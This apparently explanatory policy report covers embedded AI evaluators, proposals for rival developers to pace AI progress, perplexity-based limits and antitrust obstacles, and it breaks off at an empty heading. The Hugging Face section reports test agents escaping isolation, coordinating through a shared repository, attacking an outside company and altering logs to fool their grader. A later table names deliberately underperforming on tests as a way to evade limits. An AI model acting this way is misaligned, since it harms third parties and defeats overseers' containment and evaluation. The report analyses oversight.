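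- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. This is useful, but it looks more like contract work than oversight.

None of the four has access to Slack, which OpenAI's employees use to talk to one another. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of them seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. Apollo can speak freely only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Under those conditions, an employee is unlikely to report that a manager ignored a warning.

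Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, which gives some protection against rumours. As a safeguard, Apollo can tell the public if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

OpenAI responded to the criticism by saying that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. It may deepen them, and it admitted Apollo and METR voluntarily. But Mowshowitz points out on thezvi that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Anthropic, by contrast, says embedded evaluators can check whether a company keeps its safety commitments.

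Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired were harsher. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". The published terms support their criticism, though former employees may have a grievance. OpenAI reportedly fired them for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the company was justified, its remaining staff have a new reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator.

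In December, Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had fully kept the commitment to employee-like access. That seems right, but OpenAI falls much further short. Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information from people who otherwise work much like its own risk staff. OpenAI gives each organisation what it needs for one agreed project.

### The choice of Accenture

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a large consulting firm, rather than METR. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two firms have also run a joint business group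 since announcing a partnership in December 2025.

The evaluators' open letter argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer it assesses. Accenture fails this test. It earns money by helping companies and governments use AI, so a damaging report about Claude could hurt its sales as well as Anthropic's. Anthropic itself wrote in October that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a developer or depend on it financially or operationally.

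Accenture could answer that it is too large to depend on any one client, and that a nonprofit that depends on access to developers is in some ways more vulnerable. It can also hire many more people than METR can. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. These are fair arguments for using Accenture to supply testing, but much weaker ones for having it judge whether Anthropic is keeping its promises. Anthropic could use Accenture for the testing and leave that judgment to others. Its talks with nonprofits that would use their own funding suggest that it may.

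### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. A bank knows its risks better than any outsider, and the examiners narrow that gap in knowledge before the bank's mistakes harm the public. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The table compares American bank examiners with METR's team.

| | Resident bank examiners | METR at Anthropic |
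|---|---|---|
| Why the company lets them in | The law requires it | Anthropic agreed to it |
| What they can do about a serious problem | Their agency can order changes and impose fines | Tell Anthropic and the public |
| Staff | Large teams who rotate between banks | Six people |
| Who pays them | The regulator, which may charge banks compulsory fees | METR's donors |
| What the public learns | Very little, since examination reports are confidential | METR's findings, with redactions |

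The most important difference between bank examiners and AI evaluators such as METR is legal power. A bank can't expel an examiner for being difficult or withhold its accounts, but an AI developer can decline to renew its agreement with an evaluator. METR is free to publish, unlike bank examiners, which partly makes up for this. But publicity works only if customers, investors or politicians react.

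Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time trying to keep up with the documents and to miss whatever they don't get to. Six people probably can't certify a whole company as safe, but they can find serious problems, as two researchers did in three weeks at OpenAI. So a flaw that METR reports deserves more weight than its failure to find one.

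More staff wouldn't completely solve this. In 2012, around a hundred federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase, but none were stationed in the trading office that lost about $6 billion. Letting evaluators choose where to look may matter as much as how many of them there are.

METR looks more independent than bank examiners only in its funding, since none of its income comes from developers. But the fees banks pay compromise examiners less than they otherwise would, because a bank can't choose its examiner or stop paying after a bad report. Critics worry that Anthropic and OpenAI select their own evaluators, and donations to METR don't change that. AI developers could pay a similar compulsory fee for evaluators chosen by a government or an independent body.

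### Terms that protect independence

The right to publish without approval is the most important term, but it does little good if the company can redact whatever it likes. The next best protection is therefore the right to tell readers what is missing. The table compares these terms in five of the arrangements.

| Arrangement in 2026 | What the company could redact | What evaluators could disclose about redactions |
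|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot at four developers | Any non-public information about itself | Those METR considered highly relevant |
| METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring | Sensitive information | Nothing |
| METR's study of Anthropic's research speed | Any non-public information | That redactions had occurred, and whether they affected important findings |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Whether METR considers them excessive |
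| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How they affect Apollo's conclusions |

These terms have improved within a year. But they protect only what evaluators write after they have seen the evidence, so the contract also has to let them choose their questions and speak privately to any employee. METR proposed private interviews as a standard condition the day before Anthropic's announcement. Employees also need protection from retaliation, because evaluators learn little from people who are afraid to talk.

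A contract could also require both sides to announce when an evaluator leaves early, and why. This would prevent the silent exits that METR's pilot allowed and make it harder for a company to drop a critic unnoticed.

Ordinary advisers have almost none of these protections, and usually sign confidentiality agreements. This may be acceptable, because people speak more frankly in private and an adviser's job is to persuade. But the public has no good way to tell an independent adviser from a captured one. It would be sensible to keep advising and evaluating separate, because someone who helped design a safeguard is a poor choice to judge whether it works.

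### Conduct that would show the terms work

If an evaluator never publishes anything unwelcome to a company, the company may be very careful or the evaluator may be holding back. METR has published unwelcome findings at least once. In a May 2026 review of how Anthropic's risk report dealt with AI systems that do AI research, METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk.

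Anthropic's response was also encouraging. Five months later, it gave METR more access than any outside evaluator had there. A company that wanted only praise would have chosen a different evaluator. Still, an argument about the quality of a survey does a company very little harm. A report the week before a model's launch that it was too dangerous to release would strain the relationship much more.

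Outsiders could also watch for METR publicly challenging a redaction, or turning down a project because the access was too narrow. Another sign would be a developer delaying a release because of what its evaluators found, and saying so. At OpenAI, the first signs should come when Apollo's four months are over and Transluce's longer assessment is due. If Apollo reports that OpenAI refused to confirm something its employees had said, and OpenAI then invites Apollo back with access to more employees, Altman's promise will look much more credible than it does now.

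## Can rival companies agree to slow down?

Evaluators inside a developer could tell its rivals whether it is keeping an agreement to slow down, but the companies have to make an agreement first. By early December 2026, the heads of several leading developers had publicly supported pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, but none had announced a limit shared with a rival. Advisers had been drafting designs for such agreements for years, so the developers had plenty to choose from.

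### A promise to help the winner

One of the earliest designs is the "assist clause" in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI worried that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) would become a race with no time for precautions. So it promised to help any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building it first. A project would typically qualify if it had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

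OpenAI could make this promise without any rival's consent, but it alone decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough. According to the July 2026 employee statement *Pacing the Frontier*, the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic both include safety in their stated missions, but neither has stopped competing with the other. The promise is least useful when several companies are about equally advanced, because each can hope to be the one that gets the help.

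### Pausing together when one model fails

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, designed a scheme for GovAI that works like this:

1. Developers, or outside testers, check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software to attack.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses work on similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models too.
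4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only after the developers reach a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the test the model failed.

During a pause, developers would also hold back related research and restrict access to similar models they had already released. Nobody can restrict access to a model once its weights are public, so participants would have to stop publishing the weights of frontier models.

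The scheme has four versions, which differ mainly in who is in charge.

| Version | Who warns the other developers | Who enforces the pause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The developer, by publishing its results | Nobody, though the public can complain | Money and prestige may matter more than complaints |
| Pausing agreement | The developer | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | A company can pay the penalty and carry on |
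| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests everyone's models | The auditor, under its contracts | Companies may refuse to give one auditor so much power |
| Required pausing | A regulator | The regulator, through fines | Legislators have to pass a law first |

Alaga and Schuett thought the mutual auditor was close to the best compromise between what society needs and what companies might accept. In 2023 they knew of only one organisation that could do the job, METR. It now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so part of this design already exists. But METR can't order either company to pause, and confidentiality rules make it hard for METR to warn one company about the other. An adviser could help by asking both companies for an exception letting METR tell rivals that a model had failed a test, without explaining how the model works.

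Alaga and Schuett left open the hardest question about the scheme, which is how dangerous a model must be to fail and how similar another model must be for its developer to pause as well. A company that is behind might want a low threshold, because a pause would give it time to catch up.

### Cooperation that slowed nobody down

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Alaga and Schuett suggested that the Forum require its members to pause when any member's model failed a test. The members chose easier forms of cooperation, such as research on testing and, from 2025, an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

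OpenAI and Anthropic went a little further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Each company let its main rival look for faults and publish them, which takes some trust. But the models were already on sale, so neither company learned what the other was training, and neither had to delay anything.

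### Anthropic's condition and OpenAI's breach

In June 2026 Anthropic asked that any slowdown include a way to verify that rivals around the world had really slowed or stopped, so that nobody could "jump ahead in secret" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Without this, Anthropic argued, slowing down could let the least cautious developers catch up. This is the position of a company that would slow down if it could be sure its rivals had too, but it was also easy to take, since Anthropic could keep going at full speed until somebody invented the verification. A software blogger, in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, called it a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

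Then, in July, AI agents breached Hugging Face. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found they could exchange messages through a shared software repository. They attacked Hugging Face because they expected to find some of the answers there, then altered the records of what they had done to fool the automated grader. According to METR's figures, reported in Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026), about 1,200 agents found this message board, around 700 took part in an attack, and one managed to run code on an outside company's systems.

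Il Foglio asked whether anyone needs a global agreement on the pace of AI to stop an agent from escaping a badly configured test. It recommended certified containment, fast incident reports and full liability for negligent companies. These remedies are sensible and would be useful whether or not anyone slows down. But OpenAI had underestimated the model, and a company that misjudges what its model can do will also misjudge how much containment it needs. More time for testing would help with both mistakes.

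### The employees' request

The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out the same month and eventually had 1,386 signatures. It asked the US government for tools that could slow AI down, but did not ask anyone to use them yet. Zvi Mowshowitz thought this let people sign even if they doubted it was time to slow down. One signatory warned that pacing would work only if countries did it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

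OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. This was easy for them too, because the request was addressed to the government. No company promised anything that outsiders could check.

### Amodei's plan and his rivals' replies

On September 12, Amodei published a three-part plan, and he gave two reasons for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that he feared a more capable group of agents with the same faults as OpenAI's could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two, spent well, could greatly reduce the risk.

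- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer admits them, as Anthropic promised to do at once.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

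Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed Amodei within two days. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) also lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among his supporters. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had spoken against slowing down two days before the essay appeared.

It is less clear what Altman and Musk had backed. Altman's reply, quoted in Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'*, accepted no particular limit, and Musk's was three words long. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concluded that neither man had endorsed the whole plan, which seems right. The evaluators were the only part of the plan that two rivals promised to put into practice, and they promised separately.

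Il Foglio explains that this part came first because it is a credible sign that a company means what it says. A company that admits evaluators gives up money, secrecy and freedom. The other parts would also restrict competitors, and a company can ask for those without giving anything up. According to The American Conservative, Amodei wrote that regulation was the most effective method because it would also reach companies unwilling to cooperate. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that, because laws take time, he wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily in the meantime.

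Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed Amodei's warning about commercial pressure but argued that the AI industry can't be relied on to restrain itself. He noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

The White House accord later that month didn't limit anyone's speed. METR's study of Anthropic's research, which ended about six weeks after Amodei's essay, found the company speeding up, so support for pacing had not yet produced a slowdown that METR could see.

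### A number to agree on

An agreement to slow down has to be based on something measurable. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist published scores that developers usually keep secret and asked rivals to agree on limits based partly on them (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next one. Perplexity measures how badly it does. Suppose the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, up to p_N:

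log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

If a model gave three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its log-perplexity would be about 1.39. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of 4, which means the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists what OpenAI observed as its models' scores fell. The table adds the perplexity for each score, calculated on the assumption that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

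| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Reason productively in steps |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Solve long-standing problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, but Pachocki expects important new abilities |

Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross an agreed limit until they can understand and monitor their models better. For example, they might first need a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. He thinks this is urgent because AI could make a flood of discoveries about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, as soon as 2027.

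The measure is useful because a developer can calculate it before a model has any users, and because it reflects better methods as well as more computing power. A METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus thought it was a better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

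Companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good models read the same file of code, and each has a total surprise of 80, measured in logarithms. One company's system cuts the file into 100 tokens, for an average of 0.80 per token. The other uses longer tokens and cuts it into 80, for an average of 1.00. If the companies had agreed not to go below 0.90, the first would have broken the agreement and the second would not. A company could stay within the limit by switching to longer tokens. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would mostly solve this problem.

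The choice of text would still be a problem. OpenAI tests its models on its own code, which its rivals can't see. Its models may also have learned from similar code by the same programmers, and would then do better on the test than an equally capable model from Google. A neutral body could test every company's models on a secret set of texts, but the companies would have to trust it with access to unfinished models.

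A bigger difficulty is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Teaching a model to reason in steps makes it far more capable without lowering its score, as Pachocki acknowledged. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. An agreement in 2023 to stop slightly below GPT-4's score would therefore have been a very weak limit, because companies could have built nearly everything OpenAI released up to late 2025 without breaking it.

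Nobody knows the lowest score a model can reach either. According to Mint's *Explained*, some of what people write is unpredictable, and progress will seem to slow as models approach that floor, even though small improvements may then mean large gains in ability. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of how the company measured the scores.

Pachocki answers some of this by proposing limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", but he did not name a first limit or a date (The Straits Times, *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*). Altman endorsed the idea, and Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped that other companies would publish their scores too. Microsoft's AI chief objected that different companies' scores are not directly comparable (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*). The Vanguard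 USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* found no other developer that had agreed to the proposal.

Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures without its code. Still, OpenAI gave its competitors useful information and got nothing for it, a bigger concession than most endorsements of pacing have involved. Anthropic could share its own scores in return. Even if the two sets of scores aren't comparable, each company's trend would show whether it was speeding up.

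### Six weeks and fourteen days

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to improve security and alignment first, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. No incident prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable, which Amodei called an experiment.

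Besides changing a date, Anthropic reassigned staff. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from expanding the models' capabilities to work such as security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. But the company's releases and smaller research projects continued. It had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier.

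These measures are unilateral and hard to check. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training starts. The 14-day rule exempts work on safety, alignment and security, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies. METR's team inside the company could presumably check the training date and how staff use a new model. Rivals would learn much more from METR's confirmation than from Amodei's essay.

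In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei asked for a law that would require more of every frontier developer, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The law would also let the government block models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities. A few hours later that day, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. The two companies were now making similar proposals but had still not made one jointly.

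### What the delay is worth

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated how long Anthropic's measures would delay dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the training delay would postpone them by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the real figure is slightly higher.

The forecasters use a computer model of AI progress in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. They estimate how long a policy would delay certain AI abilities by comparing when AI reaches them with and without the policy. Because many inputs are uncertain, the simulated delays vary widely, so the forecasters report the median.

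Two or three days is about 6% of the six weeks. The figure is probably this small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the training run benefits from better methods when it starts. A waiting period slows the process by which each model helps build the next one, and the lost time adds up. The table gives the group's median estimates of how long two such periods would postpone two milestones.

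| Waiting period | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates depend on generous assumptions. The 14-day figures are based on the rule staying in force throughout the period when AI is rapidly improving AI. For the longer wait, the group assumed that it would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model.

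Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since a six-week delay may use up much of Anthropic's lead while giving the world only two or three extra days. This is a good argument for coordination, because a company that delays alone bears most of the burden of a slowdown and gets little of the benefit.

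The estimate measures only time, not what the engineers achieve after moving to safety work or the value of learning how a waiting period works in practice, which Lifland also welcomes. If Anthropic's better security prevented the theft of a dangerous model, the delay could be worth far more than a few days.

### China and others who stay out

How much Chinese participation matters depends on how long safety research needs. Amodei hopes a year or two would help a great deal. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the United States can't slow down for that long alone because its lead over China is much shorter.

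Even the slowdown of a year or two that Amodei discusses would be hard to fit within the American lead, which he says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. He wants to lengthen that lead by keeping advanced chips from China, protecting models from theft and stopping companies from training their models on the answers of American ones. If this worked, the United States could slow down for longer without losing its lead. But these measures could also convince the Chinese government that the slowdown was a trick.

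Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei considers stopping both infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, wants Amodei to say whether he would still oppose an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. This is a good question because Amodei's worry about authoritarian states would no longer apply, though he would still have to consider the benefits of AI.

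Verification across borders is harder still. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares Amodei's hope for a limit on recursive self-improvement with Cold War arms control treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limit missiles because satellites could count them. In 1963 they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere but not underground, where neither side could reliably detect them. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where an AI is answering users' questions. So an agreement with China would need inspectors in data centres, or would have to start with something easier to verify.

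Amodei suggests four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The lower levels look much more achievable. In September, the United States and China set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised. The hotline doesn't slow anyone down, but it could give Chinese officials direct evidence of the danger. The New Indian Express cites a model of a two-player race in which the trailing player stops racing if it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not if it has fewer chips.

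Both governments rejected Amodei's September plan. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days, and said that whoever wins AI wins.

A smaller agreement might still do some good. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic now dominate the frontier. If he is right, they could slow it down by themselves, but only until another developer caught up. That might take other American developers a few months, and the leading Chinese ones perhaps six months or a year. A developer that publishes its model's weights creates a more lasting problem, because nobody can withdraw the model afterwards.

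### What a real agreement would need

Companies would first have to agree on what to limit. The table compares four proposals. The last two columns are judgements about how each might work.

| What to limit | Who proposed it | What an inspector would check | How a company could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Pachocki | Scores on a hidden set of texts | Improve the model after pretraining |
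| Dangerous capabilities | Alaga and Schuett, and Amodei | Results of agreed tests | Test carelessly, or train models to do badly on the tests |
| Computing power for AI research | Lifland | Chips and records of their use | Find more efficient methods, or call the research something else |
| Time before a new model helps with research | Amodei | Records of how staff use the model | Call the research safety work |

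No single limit looks reliable, so a good agreement would probably combine at least two. For example, a cap on computing power would be much harder to evade if companies also had to report a sudden fall in perplexity.

The agreement would have to list which activities a company must stop when it reaches the limit. A ban on releases alone would accomplish little, since a developer could keep using the model internally to build the next one. The agreement would also need a way to end the pause. Pachocki's example of a better monitor is a start, but somebody has to decide whether a particular monitor is good enough, and a company that is losing money every day shouldn't make that decision alone.

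Inspectors would need permission to warn the other members quickly. METR can currently publish findings about Anthropic, after any redactions, but publishing a report takes time, and a rival may have to decide within days whether to continue its own slowdown.

The penalties for cheating would also have to outweigh the gains. Contractual fines might be enough for small violations. For larger ones, the leading chief executives already want some form of outside oversight, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found in July that they disagreed about what form it should take. Amodei preferred a federal agency that could block a model at once, as the aviation regulator can ground an aircraft. Hassabis preferred a standards body funded by industry and overseen by the government, with reviews that would be voluntary at first. Altman wanted an international forum, led by the United States, that would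 certify countries and companies and could deny them access to models and markets. The US government has some experience overseeing AI companies. According to Parekh, it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June, then restricted access to OpenAI's.

Finally, the agreement should specify what happens if an outsider catches up. Limits that lapse automatically would reassure companies that they won't be stuck behind a reckless rival, but would let the outsider end the slowdown for everyone. A better rule might relax the limits in stages, and only after the inspectors confirm what the outsider has built.

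As a much smaller first step, OpenAI could adopt Anthropic's 14-day wait, and both companies could let METR check their records and tell each whether the other had complied. Anthropic already follows the rule, Altman says he wants common limits, and METR works with both companies. By Lifland's estimates, even this might delay the most important milestones by two to four weeks if the companies kept it up. An adviser could draft the agreement in a few pages, though the companies' lawyers would first ask whether rivals may legally agree to it.

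## Does competition law allow rivals to agree?

American competition (antitrust) law leaves AI developers plenty of room to warn one another about dangers and study safety together. An agreement to build AI more slowly is much harder to defend, however good the reasons for it. Four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming the companies made such an agreement in public.

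### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890, forbids every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would outlaw many ordinary contracts, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. They have two main ways of deciding which restraints are unreasonable.

Suppose the only two bakeries in a town agree on the price of bread. A court would condemn the agreement without asking whether the price was fair. Lawyers call such agreements illegal per se, or illegal in themselves. If the bakeries instead shared the cost of a laboratory that tests flour, a court would apply the "rule of reason", which weighs the good an agreement does for competition against the harm:

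1. The customers have to show that the agreement harmed competition.
2. The bakeries then have to show that it also helped competition, for instance by leading to better bread.
3. The customers can still win if the bakeries could have got the same benefit from a less restrictive agreement.

Courts usually treat an agreement between rivals to produce less like price-fixing, because scarcity raises prices. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a court could also automatically condemn a coordinated pause, because rivals would be promising one another to halt work on new models and keep them off the market. A slowdown is less extreme, but subscribers would still wait longer for a better model. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court classifies as a bare restriction on output.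 Companies that lose in court owe their victims three times the damage, and the government can prosecute the worst violations as crimes.

Developers could argue that a pact to slow a dangerous technology is too new to condemn automatically, because courts reserve that treatment for arrangements they know well. But *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) may not help them much. The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on televised college football because a sports league can't exist unless rivals agree on some things, whereas companies already sell AI models without such agreements.

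Section 1 applies only to agreements, so Anthropic can delay a training run, and OpenAI can notice and do the same, without breaking it. But it is difficult to prove that two companies acted separately. Three makers of memory chips, accused of jointly restricting supply, argued that each had made its own rational choice. In November 2026 a federal judge in northern California let the case proceed, comparing the companies to "hawks flying in formation", according to The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (2026). An appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a similar case against the same three companies in 2022, so even specialists can't easily predict what a court will treat as an agreement.

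### The engineers who thought competition was dangerous

In the 1970s, the National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethical rule against competitive bidding. Clients had to choose an engineer before they could discuss the fee. The government sued, and the society argued that engineers who competed on price would do careless work that endangered the public.

The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, calling it "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It held that Congress had already chosen competition, so judges couldn't consider whether competition was bad for a particular industry. The Court didn't decide whether cheap engineering was safe. An industry that wanted an exception had to ask Congress for one.

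This is awkward for pacing, because the case for coordination is that each developer would be more careful if competition allowed it. That may be true in a prisoner's dilemma, but it is close to the argument the Court refused to consider. The customers suing the developers rely on the same principle. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

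Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. But people who drive over a badly designed bridge usually didn't hire the engineer either, so the difference is one of scale.

A more promising defence is that a safety agreement improves competition. Customers can't easily tell how safe a model is, so a common test could help them compare models and give developers a reason to compete on safety. In 1978 the Court left room for ethical rules that promote competition. This defence works well for an agreement to publish test results but badly for one to cap training.

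### Which kinds of coordination are risky

The US Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said in 2014 that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes the 2014 statement as a useful model for AI, but warns that it doesn't clearly cover talks about release dates, capabilities or the pace of development. The risk levels in the table are judgements, based partly on the distinction between sharing technical security information and discussing those topics.

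| What rivals do together | Legal risk | Main reason | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share incident reports | Low | Companies learn about a danger, not about each other's plans | Leave out prices, customers and launch dates |
| Adopt common tests | Low to moderate | Tests help buyers, but can shut out small rivals | Let anyone take part, and keep the tests affordable |
| Do joint safety research | Low to moderate | It can produce knowledge no company would pay for alone | Let each company keep doing its own research |
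| Agree on conditions for release | High | Companies give up some of their freedom to decide when to launch | Ask a regulator to set the conditions |
| Agree on limits on computing power or training | Very high | The agreement directly restricts what companies develop | Ask Congress to set the limits |

Common tests deserve some caution because companies have abused safety standards before. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire safety association with new members to vote down the use of plastic conduit. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that they had no immunity from an antitrust suit. A test so expensive that only five developers could afford it would invite a similar complaint, even if its designers meant well.

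Coordinating through a third party reduces the antitrust risk only somewhat. Alaga and Schuett suggested that a third party, such as a single auditor for all developers, could avoid some antitrust concerns. Felstead agrees that separate contracts with an auditor are easier to defend than a direct agreement between developers. But if one developer's failed test forces another to stop work, the contracts still operate like an agreement between the two.

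Felstead's most troubling point is that the features that make a pause effective also make it easier to attack in court. Companies in a stag hunt need clear promises, a way to check on one another and, ideally, penalties for cheating. A plaintiff could use all three to prove that an agreement existed. A vague understanding is harder to prove but less likely to persuade anyone to slow down.

Competition law affects even a modest pact in which OpenAI and Anthropic both follow the 14-day wait and METR checks them. OpenAI could adopt the wait alone at little legal risk. Negotiating it with Anthropic would be riskier, because the two companies would be agreeing to delay research on competing products. METR could reduce the risk somewhat by publishing its findings, so that customers can also see them, rather than reporting privately to the two companies.

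### What the research law protects

Congress has already made some room for joint research through the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The law dates from 1984, and Congress extended it to joint production in 1993 and to organisations that develop standards in 2004. It offers two main protections:

- Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture by the rule of reason, so they can't condemn it automatically.
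- Partners who notify the DOJ and the FTC within 90 days of signing owe only the actual damage if they lose, rather than three times as much.

Holland & Knight calls this protection partial. The partners can still lose a case under the rule of reason. The standards provision protects the organisation that writes a standard, but not the companies that take part. The Act also excludes most agreements about how the partners market their products, and any restriction on their other research unless they reasonably need it to protect confidential information.

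The exclusion for other research matters most for pacing. OpenAI and Anthropic could set up a joint laboratory to study deceptive models and claim the Act's protection. But the Act wouldn't cover a promise to each other not to train larger models until the laboratory had succeeded.

### The customers' lawsuit

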